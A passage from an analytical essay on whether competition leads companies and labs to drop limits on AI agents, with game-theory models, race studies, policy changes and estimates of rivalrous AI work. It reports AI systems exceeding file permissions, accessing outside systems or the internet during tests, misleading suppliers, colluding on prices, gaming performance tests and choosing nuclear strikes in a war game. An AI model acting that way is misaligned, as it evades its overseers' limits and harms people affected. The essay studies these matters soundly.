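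The agent's goal was harmless, and its principal's presumably was too. The agent still treated access to the files as worth taking, much as an agent might use a password because it works. So an agent can exceed its permission even without a contest. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same agent, under the same limits, exceeds them more often when a rival is present.

The Medicare breach also shows that a log helps a system's owner only if someone tells them what it recorded. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports that OpenAI took months to disclose what had happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes delays within the Australian government as well. In a penetration test, the testers would have had a contact to call that night.

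## Do limits on scope and horizon survive when rivals can drop theirs?

The furniture retailer's tester loses nothing by keeping to its list of targets, because the client wrote the list and nobody else is competing to attack the same servers. Deployers that compete for customers, however, can lose business by limiting their agents.

Suppose companies A and B use AI agents to bid for the same contracts. Both forbid the agents from buying up a competitor's suppliers and have a person approve every bid. The table shows their yearly profits in millions, with A's first.

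| | B keeps its limits | B drops its limits |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its limits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops its limits** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A earns 1 more by dropping its limits, whatever B does. It earns 4 instead of 3 if B keeps its limits, and 2 instead of 1 if B drops them. B is in the same position, so both drop their limits and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each by keeping them. New Jersey's towns and unions faced the same dilemma over whether to use lawyers.

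An expected penalty above 1 reverses the choice. If a regulator catches 25 per cent of violations, the fine has to be more than 4, which is the most a violator can earn in a year. If it catches half, a fine just above 2 is enough. Better detection is therefore especially useful against firms that couldn't pay a large fine. Either way, someone needs authority over both companies.

### When this is the wrong game

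The dilemma depends on the payoffs. If customers or insurers add more than 1 to the payoff of a company that keeps its limits, both companies will keep them without any penalty. Some limits may also put a company at very little disadvantage. In the vending tests, for example, honest agents sometimes finished first.

Or suppose a company that drops its limits alone earns 2.5 instead of 4, because customers who see its agents make mistakes can move to the more careful rival. Each company then does best by copying the other. With these numbers, A should keep its limits if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to keep its own. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, and good evidence of what the other company is doing can be enough for both to keep their limits.

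*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) argues that AI development is a true dilemma if its payoffs follow the same pattern as the profits in the table. It also gives AI governance the worst score in a comparison that includes climate change and nuclear weapons. The scores are Dasdan's own judgments, so they are much weaker evidence than his proofs about the game.

Rivals also usually meet more than once. Suppose each company keeps its limits until it catches the other cheating, and then drops its own for good. If profits a round later count for $\delta$ times as much as profits now, and it takes $k$ rounds to notice a violation, keeping the limits pays when

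$$\delta^k \ge \frac{1}{2}$$

With $\delta = 0.9$, restraint survives if a violation is discovered within six rounds, but not if discovery takes seven. As with repeat dealing in negotiations, this works only if the deployers themselves care about later profits.

### Races between laboratories

Companies that develop AI face a similar choice about how fast to go. Limiting speed is different from limiting scope or horizon, but the fear of losing to a less careful rival is the same, and economists have modelled it in more detail.

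In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) considers three laboratories during a "takeoff", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Moving faster makes a laboratory more likely to win a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any one laboratory ruins all three.

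Let $V$ be the reduction in the industry's cumulative hazard if every laboratory takes one month longer. (For small risks, cumulative hazard is roughly the probability of a catastrophe.) A common rule that maximised the laboratories' joint profits would accept the extra month if $V$ is at least the monthly discount rate, $r$. But when $N$ laboratories choose separately, each accepts it only if

$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

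Each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it adds, which is why $r$ becomes $Nr$. The last term comes from the contest and depends on how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning ($\kappa$) and on the prize's share of the industry's total value ($\pi$). With Gan's numbers, a month's delay is justified under the common rule if it reduces the hazard by 0.0025, but a racing laboratory would delay a month only for a reduction of 0.083, 33 times as much.

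| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to the common rule's pace | 0.06% for that one, 35% for the others | Differs between them | 57% |
| The prize ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One laboratory restraining itself alone achieves about 27 per cent of what the common rule does. Its two rivals slow down somewhat instead of speeding up to take advantage.

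The exact figures are not very reliable. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose $\kappa$ so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability. The model therefore cannot show that competition is this strong. It also leaves out revenue from customers during the takeoff, which is probably partly why the common rule cuts capability research to almost nothing. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the common rule still lowers it to about 4 per cent, but the contest accounts for less of the difference.

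Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit speed. The model's three laboratories respond to extra safety work by racing faster. If all three devote a quarter of their computing power to safety instead of 5 per cent, they raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. A common rule with the same share for safety would cut it to 4 per cent.

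### When fear is enough

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful about restraint without a regulator. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time and see what the other does. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, $g$, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits forever.

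If both firms race, each one's profit grows at a rate $m$ until disaster strikes. If both stay exactly level with safety, profit grows at only $gm$, but there is no danger. They are better off pacing themselves when the hazard they would face by racing, suitably averaged over time, is at least

$$(1-g)m$$

For example, if racing makes profits grow by 10 per cent a year and safety advances at half the top speed, pacing is better once the hazard reaches 5 per cent a year.

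The firms may not reach the better of the two outcomes. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when risk is low, and that perpetual racing is not an equilibrium when risk is high. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in the stag hunt. Pacing is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its most capable systems for a while, because it can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

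These firms show restraint because the danger threatens their own profits. In many competitive tasks, the harm from dropping a limit falls on a rival or a bystander. An agent that overwhelms an opponent with document requests doesn't put its owner's business at risk in the way a shared catastrophe would, so these results give less reason to expect restraint in such tasks.

The company that most needs to catch up may be the most likely to drop its limits. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants raced an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to what the opponent had just done, and they chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. Several of the language models in Touchent's war game were also more likely to launch a nuclear strike when losing.

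### Does the market punish loose agents?

A deployer has some reason to control its agents even without competition or fines, because it loses money when they waste time. Two economic models from 2026 examine how strong this incentive is.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of checking the result. A company uses an agent if it is cheaper than a person, and checks the agent's work if the check fits its budget. The cost of checking a task is

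$$c_H = \frac{w\,t}{S}$$

where $w$ is the wage, $t$ is how long it takes to find out whether the work was good, and $S$ is the checker's experience. This supports short tasks, because a result that shows its quality within a day is cheaper to check than one that takes a year. But as agents get cheaper, companies also give them long tasks that nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues measure the resulting harm as

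$$X = (1-\tau)(1-s)L$$

where $L$ is the amount of work agents do, $s$ is the share of it that people can check, and $\tau$ is how well the agents' aims match their owners' (1 is a perfect match). With 1,000 units of work, 60 per cent of it checkable and $\tau = 0.9$, the harm is 40 units. If $\tau$ falls to 0.7, it triples to 120.

Improving $\tau$ takes skilled people away from building more capable agents. Catalini and colleagues argue that strong rivalry turns this tradeoff into a prisoner's dilemma and drives alignment down to its minimum. They haven't estimated how strong the rivalry is, so their argument is a reason for concern rather than a forecast.

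*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) describes how prices can give AI agents some incentive to do useful work. Each firm's agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and something its owner doesn't want, such as gaming a performance test. The agent cares about both the firm's profit and the test score. When many agents neglect useful work, firms hire fewer people to work alongside them, and wages fall. Each additional unit of useful computing then earns more, so the agents shift capacity back to it.

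This discipline weakens if misused capacity also raises the chance of a loss that hits every firm. The loss would reduce profits but leave test scores intact, so the greater danger makes useful work less attractive to the agents. The economy can then settle into either of two equilibria, one with little misuse and one with a lot. Pinter asked AI models for plausible numbers, which implied a single equilibrium with fairly little misuse. It is odd to measure a risk that comes from AI models by asking AI models, and he presents the exercise as exploratory.

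In this model, if every firm checks its agent more, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which partly cancels the benefit of checking. Pinter finds that firms could all gain by moving a little money from extra capacity to checking, provided they did it together.

Pinter's agents waste their owners' money, which gives the owners a reason to object, but an agent that exceeds its limits in a contest may be making money for its owner. The retailer whose agent misleads suppliers gets cheaper drinks, so it may benefit from the misconduct until a supplier notices.

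### Safety policies that depend on competitors

The best-documented case of a company loosening a limit because of its rivals is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and committed the company to pause development if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

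Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if one developer paused while others went on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic writes that this situation had not yet arisen. It changed the policy because of what competitors might do, and cited no case in which its restraint had let a reckless rival overtake it.

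Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) cites as reasons the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold, slow action by governments, and the possibility that one company couldn't implement some of the planned safeguards alone. It kept the existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, which it had been able to introduce alone at reasonable cost. In the simple game, a company keeps a limit alone only if doing so costs it less than the reward for keeping the limit or the expected penalty for dropping it, and a low-cost limit is more likely to meet that condition.

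The new policy still contains commitments, but they depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that costs no more | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

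Anthropic says it would strongly consider a delay in a close race against careless competitors, but it doesn't promise one. A pause would probably set it back most in that situation. However, its policy now requires regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some cases. If the race is a stag hunt, these reports could help by giving competitors a reason to trust each other.

OpenAI added such a clause before Anthropic did. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 said that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and that it would announce any such change publicly. Competition has also encouraged developers to adopt safeguards. Within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones.

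### A customer that objected to limits

On the day it published the new policy, Anthropic was under pressure to give up a different limit. Its contracts with the American military prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused on the 26th. In March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and his department ordered its removal within 180 days.

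The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August, a federal judge in California found that a parallel designation was unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

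Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. But its decision also changes the incentives for every other supplier. Although customers can reward a supplier for setting limits, in this case a very large customer punished one for doing so. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, some of which a competitor can take by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

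Even so, Anthropic kept both prohibitions. It argues that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Neither argument weakens if a competitor sells the same service, but the case for a pause weakens when others carry on, because a pause is meant to reduce a danger that they also create. That may be why the company gave up the pause and kept the prohibitions in the same week, though outsiders can't be sure.

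### Limits that users give up

Much of the loosening happens one user at a time. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use Claude Code, found that new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. The longest 0.1 per cent of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months, though the typical stretch lasted only about 45 seconds.

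Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to stepping in when something looked wrong. This can work well for a program the user can test, but it is riskier for an email to a competitor, which the user can't take back. The study doesn't show that rivals caused the change. People may have learned to trust the agent, or got tired of approving each action.

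Personal agents have much wider access. In December 2026, Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* that OpenAI had opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through any accounts the user connects, and they can start tasks on their own initiative. They compete with Meta's Muse. According to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse within a month and a half.

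An agent like this has broad scope and no natural end date. Competition probably makes a more restricted agent harder to sell, since an assistant that can't read email is much less useful than one that can. But users would want that access even if there were only one supplier. The stronger competitive effect may come later, if a user whose agent haggles or applies for jobs finds that everyone else's agent has more freedom.

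### Limits that lasted

In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run to strengthen its safeguards, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a hacking test (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

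According to OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company's frontier training now has no live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI adopted these limits on scope without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

The September pause was short, however. With Gan's value for $\kappa$, arriving 11 days later reduces a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 3 per cent, and arriving a year later by about 60 per cent. Both pauses also followed incidents that had embarrassed the company and could have happened again. They show that a leading developer can stop for days or weeks during a race, but they are weak evidence that it would stop for a year.

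Limits that bind everyone have lasted longer. When a stock exchange's circuit breaker halts trading, no firm loses business to a rival that keeps trading. Arms control is a harder test, because no authority stands above the countries that sign a treaty.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed American and Soviet inspectors to visit each other's bases and watch the gates of a missile factory. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme after signing it. The two kinds of weapon differ in other ways, but the comparison supports the idea that a limit needs somebody to check it.

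An AI agent's limits are harder to inspect than a missile. The agent's owner can change a permission in seconds and change it back before an inspector arrives. Large training runs are easier to monitor because they need a lot of computing power. Dasdan compares AI with past arms-control successes on eight points and judges AI the harder case on most. He also points to the war between Russia and Ukraine, where both sides rapidly expanded their use of drones despite international talks about limiting such weapons.

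### May competitors agree to hold back?

If neither company will keep its limits unless the other does, both could promise to keep them. Such a promise between competitors can break antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to develop AI more slowly resembles a cartel in some ways, because customers wait longer for better products and the companies face less pressure from each other.

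AI companies faced a lawsuit almost as soon as they began to talk about slowing down. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Public support for the same idea is much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract, but a lawsuit can still make companies more cautious about discussing safety with each other.

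Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow such discussions. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. OpenAI says it will work with other laboratories on voluntary standards "with or without government support". In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

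Some cooperation between rivals is already fairly safe under antitrust law. Gan notes that the Department of Justice judges qualifying research ventures and standards work under a *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Courts normally condemn price fixing without that weighing. A shared method for testing whether agents stay inside their permissions should therefore be much easier to defend than an agreement on what to charge for those agents. An agreement on how fast to develop AI falls between the two, and even the regular meetings planned under the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns.

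The experts have good reason to be wary of an exemption, because the agents in the vending tests also agreed to restrain themselves, and their customers paid higher prices. Agreements differ in who gains when a member breaks them. Customers get cheaper drinks if one seller leaves a price cartel, but other people get hurt if one company drops a ban on breaking into rivals' systems. An exemption could cover limits like that ban and exclude agreements on prices, output and the division of customers, but companies would have an incentive to describe a commercial limit as a safety measure.

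A law that sets the same limits for everyone would remove the need for companies to agree on them. It could also provide the inspections and fines that a voluntary promise lacks. But a national law can't bind a competitor that develops and sells its agents abroad, and in military and intelligence work the main rival is usually another state.

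## How much of the demand for AI work is for advantage over others?

Inspections and common rules for competitive agents would be expensive, and whether they are worth it depends partly on how much competitive work AI does. Nobody seems to have measured this directly. Statistics on jobs and AI use sort work by activity, such as writing or programming, but whether work is competitive depends on its purpose.

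A rough calculation from American job figures suggests that between 4 and 20 per cent of work is done mainly to gain an advantage over others. The share for AI work may be quite different, and it could rise or fall as AI gets cheaper.

### Turner's farmers

Turner (2018), in *Capitalism in the age of robots*, imagines 100 farmers who learn to grow twice as much food each. Fifty of them can now feed everyone, so the other 50 need something else to do. If they make washing machines, people are better off. If instead 25 become criminals and 25 become police officers who protect the farmers from them, everyone has an occupation, but there is no more food than before and nothing new to enjoy.

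Adair Turner, who once chaired Britain's financial regulator, thinks a good deal of modern work is like this, though most of it is legal. His examples include divorce lawyers, tax advisers and the officials who check their work, much financial trading, and advertising that promotes one brand at another's expense. He calls such work "distributive", because it mainly affects who gets what, and contrasts it with "creative" work. He also calls it zero-sum, using the term more loosely than a game theorist would to mean that extra effort on one side tends to cancel extra effort on the other.

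Turner warns that one activity can be both creative and distributive. A famous university teaches its students, but a place there also shows employers that they were good enough to get in. The second benefit is relative, because it would disappear if everyone got in.

Turner expects distributive work to take up a growing share of the economy. If machines halve the work of cleaning a hotel room, hotels will probably need fewer cleaners, since people want only so many clean rooms. If machines halve the work of finding legal precedents, lawyers may simply research each case more thoroughly. Automation would then reduce jobs in production but not in contests such as lawsuits. He considers this growth almost certain unless people choose to work much less.

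In Project Syndicate's *The Zero-Sum Economy*, Turner says that the share of zero-sum activity is inherently difficult to measure, but he gives some figures. About 17.6 per cent of American jobs were in management and administration, and these accounted for 30 per cent of all pay. Over 20 years, financial and business services had grown from 15 to 18 per cent of jobs and from 20 to 24 per cent of output.

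These figures show where rivalrous work might be, but not how much of it there is. A manager may spend the morning arranging shifts and the afternoon trying to take a customer from a competitor. Some of the growth in business services may also be existing work that has been reclassified. If a factory closes its accounts department and hires an accounting firm to do the same work, business services grow without any increase in rivalry.

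### Rivalry and waste are different things

Economists have tried to estimate a related gap between a profession's effect on society and what its members earn. In *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent*, Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2015) use such estimates to work out how taxes could steer talented people towards more useful careers. They build on a 1991 argument by Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny that professions differ in how much of their earnings reflects a benefit to society.

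Lockwood and colleagues cite an estimate that the financial profession gains income worth 1.4 per cent of GDP through *rent-seeking*, which means gaining income without creating anything of matching value. They also cite an estimate that medical research brings other people benefits worth more than 15 per cent of GDP. They describe these estimates as highly uncertain. In the abstract of another version of the paper, they list law alongside finance among the professions considered in the literature to be less useful to society than their pay suggests, and they describe such effects as "currently poorly measured". The sizes of these effects are central to their results.

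Even perfect estimates of this kind would not give the rivalrous share of work. Power-seeking depends on whether a task rewards an advantage over a rival, whatever the task does for society. Two laboratories racing to patent the same cancer drug each have a reason to hoard data and hire away the other's staff, even though their work may be enormously valuable to patients. A report that nobody reads is a waste of time, but writing it is not an attempt to beat anyone.

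### A rough estimate

If an activity makes up a share $s_i$ of all work and a fraction $r_i$ of it is rivalrous, the rivalrous share of the whole economy is

$$R = \sum_i s_i r_i$$

The fractions have to be judgments, so the table gives a low and a high estimate for each of five activities with obvious rivals. The low estimates count only work against an actual opponent, such as a lawsuit. The high estimates also count preparation, such as a contract clause that a lawyer writes with a future lawsuit in mind.

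| Activity | Low | High | What is not mainly for advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal services | 30% | 70% | Wills, and advice on how to obey the law |
| Securities trading | 40% | 90% | Trades that move a risk to someone willing to bear it |
| Advertising | 30% | 80% | News of a product that buyers had never heard of |
| Security | 60% | 95% | Protection against accidents and lost passwords |
| Defence | 60% | 95% | Disaster relief and medical care |

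For example, if legal services made up 2 per cent of an economy, they would add between 0.6 and 1.4 percentage points to $R$. But adding up these five industries would leave out a lot of rivalry elsewhere, such as a car manufacturer's tax planning. Turner's two broad categories cover more of it, but they also include a great deal of ordinary work.

The categories overlap because some managers work in financial and business services. If managers are as common there as in the rest of the economy, about 3 per cent of all jobs fall into both (17.6 per cent of 18 per cent). The next table counts those jobs only once.

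| Group | Share of jobs | Rivalrous fraction | Adds to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial and business services | 18% | 15% to 50% | 2.7 to 9.0 points |
| Management and administration elsewhere | 14.4% | 5% to 30% | 0.7 to 4.3 points |
| All other work | 67.6% | 1% to 10% | 0.7 to 6.8 points |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **4.1 to 20.1 points** |

The fractions in the first row are lower than those for lawyers and traders because the group also includes people who process payments and keep accounts. The fraction in the second row is low if we count managers mainly as organisers, and high if we give more weight to their competition over customers and budgets. The last row includes police officers and salespeople as well as nurses and builders.

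The last row is the easiest to get wrong, because it covers so many jobs. Raising its upper fraction from 10 per cent to 20 per cent would lift the top of the range from 20 per cent to 27 per cent. The estimate also has no separate row for the armed forces, so it may be too low for a country with a large army, and the job figures are about eight years old.

Rivalrous work probably accounts for a larger share of money than of jobs. The first row has 24 per cent of output and managers receive 30 per cent of pay, so the same fractions give a share of about 5 to 24 per cent. This estimate is even rougher because it mixes output with pay.

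Double counting also arises with money. Suppose a drinks company sells $50 million of drinks and pays a law firm $1 million to sue a competitor. The price of the drinks has to cover the legal fee, so adding the law firm's revenue to the drinks company's sales would count the $1 million twice. National accounts avoid this by treating the fee as an *intermediate* service, one that a company uses up in making something else. Turner points out that GDP therefore includes a divorce lawyer's work for a husband as a final service, but not the work of a lawyer on the drinks company's staff.

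### What people ask AI to do

Most chatbot use is not obviously aimed at gaining an advantage over a rival. A 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers found that more than 70 per cent of ChatGPT use was not for work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that practical advice has become the largest category, with 28.1 per cent of requests, and that coding help has fallen to 4.6 per cent.

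OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work requests from nearly 100 countries into 165 activities. In the United States in early 2026, the largest was making decisions and solving problems, with 21.6 per cent of work requests, followed by thinking creatively with 15.6 per cent; recording information had 11.8 per cent (Rijo, *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, 2026). Any of these activities could be part of competing with a rival, but need not be. A decision, for example, might be about which printer to buy or how to drive a competitor out of a town.

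In its March report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) highlighted two kinds of automated work whose share of traffic from software developers' own programs had at least doubled in three months. One was trading and market operations, such as watching prices and proposing investments. The other was sales, including researching potential customers and drafting unsolicited emails.

Few kinds of commercial work are closer to zero-sum than trading, so the doubling of its share is the most direct sign of growing competitive use. But the share may have started very small, and three months is a short period. Sales emails are a less clear case, since some of them tell a buyer about something useful.

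Some of this demand appears to come from hobbyists, since quantitative trading was among the uses of Claude Code that rose most at weekends (Anthropic, June 2026). Personal use of Claude's chat and office tools also rises at weekends, from around 35 per cent of conversations to just under 50 per cent. Recipes and sleep advice hardly involve a rival, but personal use includes some contests, such as a tenant's dispute with a landlord.

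None of this evidence covers the whole market. OpenAI's data on work activities leave out company accounts and Codex, its agent for programming and other work, so they probably miss much of the work that companies give to agents. Military and intelligence work on classified networks presumably doesn't appear in such reports. That work is also hard to estimate from government contracts, because a defence ministry can use the same model to choose targets or to fill in travel forms.

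### Why the categories hide rivalry

A hospital might ask an AI system to speed up its code so that doctors see scans sooner, and a trading firm might ask for the same thing so that it can buy shares before anyone else. The requests can be identical, and both would be counted as programming in a usage report. Computing accounts for roughly 30 per cent of Claude use, so the estimated share of AI work done for advantage over others could change considerably depending on how much of that code is meant to help someone beat a rival.

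*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows how much information gets lost this way. Bick, Blandin and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of American workers which of their tasks they used AI for, then compared the answers with classifications of chat records from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. No two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4.

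One reason is that the software that classifies chats usually doesn't know the user's occupation. It labelled more than 15 per cent of OpenAI's chats "edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4 per cent of workers are in occupations that officially include that task. For most people, editing is part of something else, such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document. If the document is a threat to sue, the label "editing" doesn't show that the user has an opponent.

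Knowing a user's occupation helps only somewhat in estimating how much AI work is rivalrous. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, matched over 800,000 work messages to the stated occupations of ChatGPT users in eight fields, including law, sales and finance. They classed 61.5 per cent of the messages as generic, meaning common to many occupations. If one in ten of those generic messages were for competing with a rival, they would add about 6 percentage points to the rivalrous share. If one in three were, they would add about 20. We cannot determine from the generic label which is closer.

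Another 16.8 per cent of the messages concerned tasks from an occupation other than the user's own. Marketing tasks were the most common of these, making up an average of 8.9 per cent of messages from workers in other fields. Counting only marketing departments' use of AI would therefore miss a lot of marketing, such as an advertisement that a designer writes for a small firm.

Managers are hard to classify for a similar reason. They made up 23 per cent of respondents to Anthropic's survey of its users, but management tasks accounted for only 4 per cent of Claude sessions, so managers were apparently using Claude for other kinds of work. A spreadsheet that values a competitor before a hostile takeover, for example, would probably count as financial analysis.

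### What happens when AI gets cheaper

Suppose customers spend 100 on AI work, with 20 going to contests and 80 to production. If the price of a unit of work falls tenfold and customers want the same amount of production as before, they now pay 8 for it. Spending on contests stays at 20, because equally matched rivals spend their savings on more work. Contests' share of spending therefore rises from 20 per cent to 20 out of 28, or 71 per cent, without anyone becoming more competitive.

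The result depends on how much more production people want at the lower price. If the price falls by a factor of $k$ and the quantity of production grows by a factor of $q$, a contest share that started at $s$ becomes

$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,q/k}$$

The table shows the result for a tenfold price fall.

| Growth in production | Spent on production | Spent on contests | Contest share |
|---|---|---|---|
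| None | 8 | 20 | 71% |
| 3 times as much | 24 | 20 | 45% |
| 10 times as much | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| 30 times as much | 240 | 20 | 8% |

If production demand grows exactly in step with the fall in price, the contest share stays at 20 per cent. If it grows faster, the share falls, so cheaper AI does not necessarily make the mix of work more competitive.

Production demand is probably growing fast. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold. Better products explain some of this growth, so it doesn't measure the response to price alone. Demand also seems to have plenty of room to grow, since Bick and colleagues found that in most occupations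 and tasks, fewer than half of the workers used AI.

Much of the growth comes from AI taking over work that people used to do, and that source will eventually run out. A company runs payroll once a month, and when AI does all of that work, cutting the price further won't make the company run it more often. At that point, the first row of the table becomes more realistic, unless people think of new things to produce. Turner's prediction for the whole economy depends on the same condition.

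Spending on AI for contests won't stay fixed in the meantime either, because AI is replacing people there too. A law firm that spends 95 on lawyers and 5 on AI for a case could shift to spending 50 on each. Its total spending on the case would be the same, but its AI spending would be ten times higher. The example therefore applies better to a market where AI already does most of the work than to the next few years.

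### Spending, tasks and the most capable systems

The rivalrous share of tasks can differ widely from the rivalrous share of spending or of the most capable systems. Suppose that 70 per cent of ChatGPT requests are personal and that 1 to 5 per cent of these are rivalrous. If the other 30 per cent have the same rivalrous share as American jobs, about 2 to 10 per cent of all requests are rivalrous. This is lower than the share for jobs because most requests are personal.

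Contests probably account for a larger share of spending than of tasks, because more valuable tasks use more computing. In June, Anthropic reported that a typical conversation about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as one from the worst-paid third. Turner observes that many zero-sum jobs are very well paid. If contests made up 10 per cent of tasks and each used twice as many tokens as other tasks, they would account for 18 per cent of the tokens.

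The most capable systems matter most for AI safety, since a stronger system can do more with whatever access it gains. The evidence is thinnest for these systems. Users choose better models for better-paid work, but the effect is modest. In the March data, each extra $10 of hourly wage raised the use of Opus, then Anthropic's strongest class of model, by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and 2.8 points in developers' own programs. The difference is 6 to 11 points for work that pays $40 an hour more.

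A wage is a poor measure of what a better model is worth in a contest, though, because any advantage over the other side's model may help a user win. Competitive users should therefore be overrepresented among buyers of the best models, but we can't tell from the published figures whether they are. Opus was used in 54 per cent of Claude Code sessions and only 10 per cent of chat and office sessions, so the strongest models are used mainly for code, where the purpose of the work is hardest to see.

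Some of the strongest systems are also not on general sale, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, which approved organisations can use for security testing. Developers use their own models for AI research. Johnston and colleagues report that the median researcher at OpenAI produced more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, while the median employee in a legal role produced 13 times as much.

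AI research counts as competitive work under some definitions but not others. It produces knowledge that many people will use, but it is also part of a race between laboratories. Suppose a developer's strongest system spends 70 per cent of its time on AI research, 20 per cent on security and 10 per cent on everything else. The competitive share is 20 per cent if only security counts, and 90 per cent if research counts too. A small competitive share among ordinary chatbot requests is therefore not very reassuring if the systems that could do the most harm have a very different mix of work.

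### What rivalry is good for

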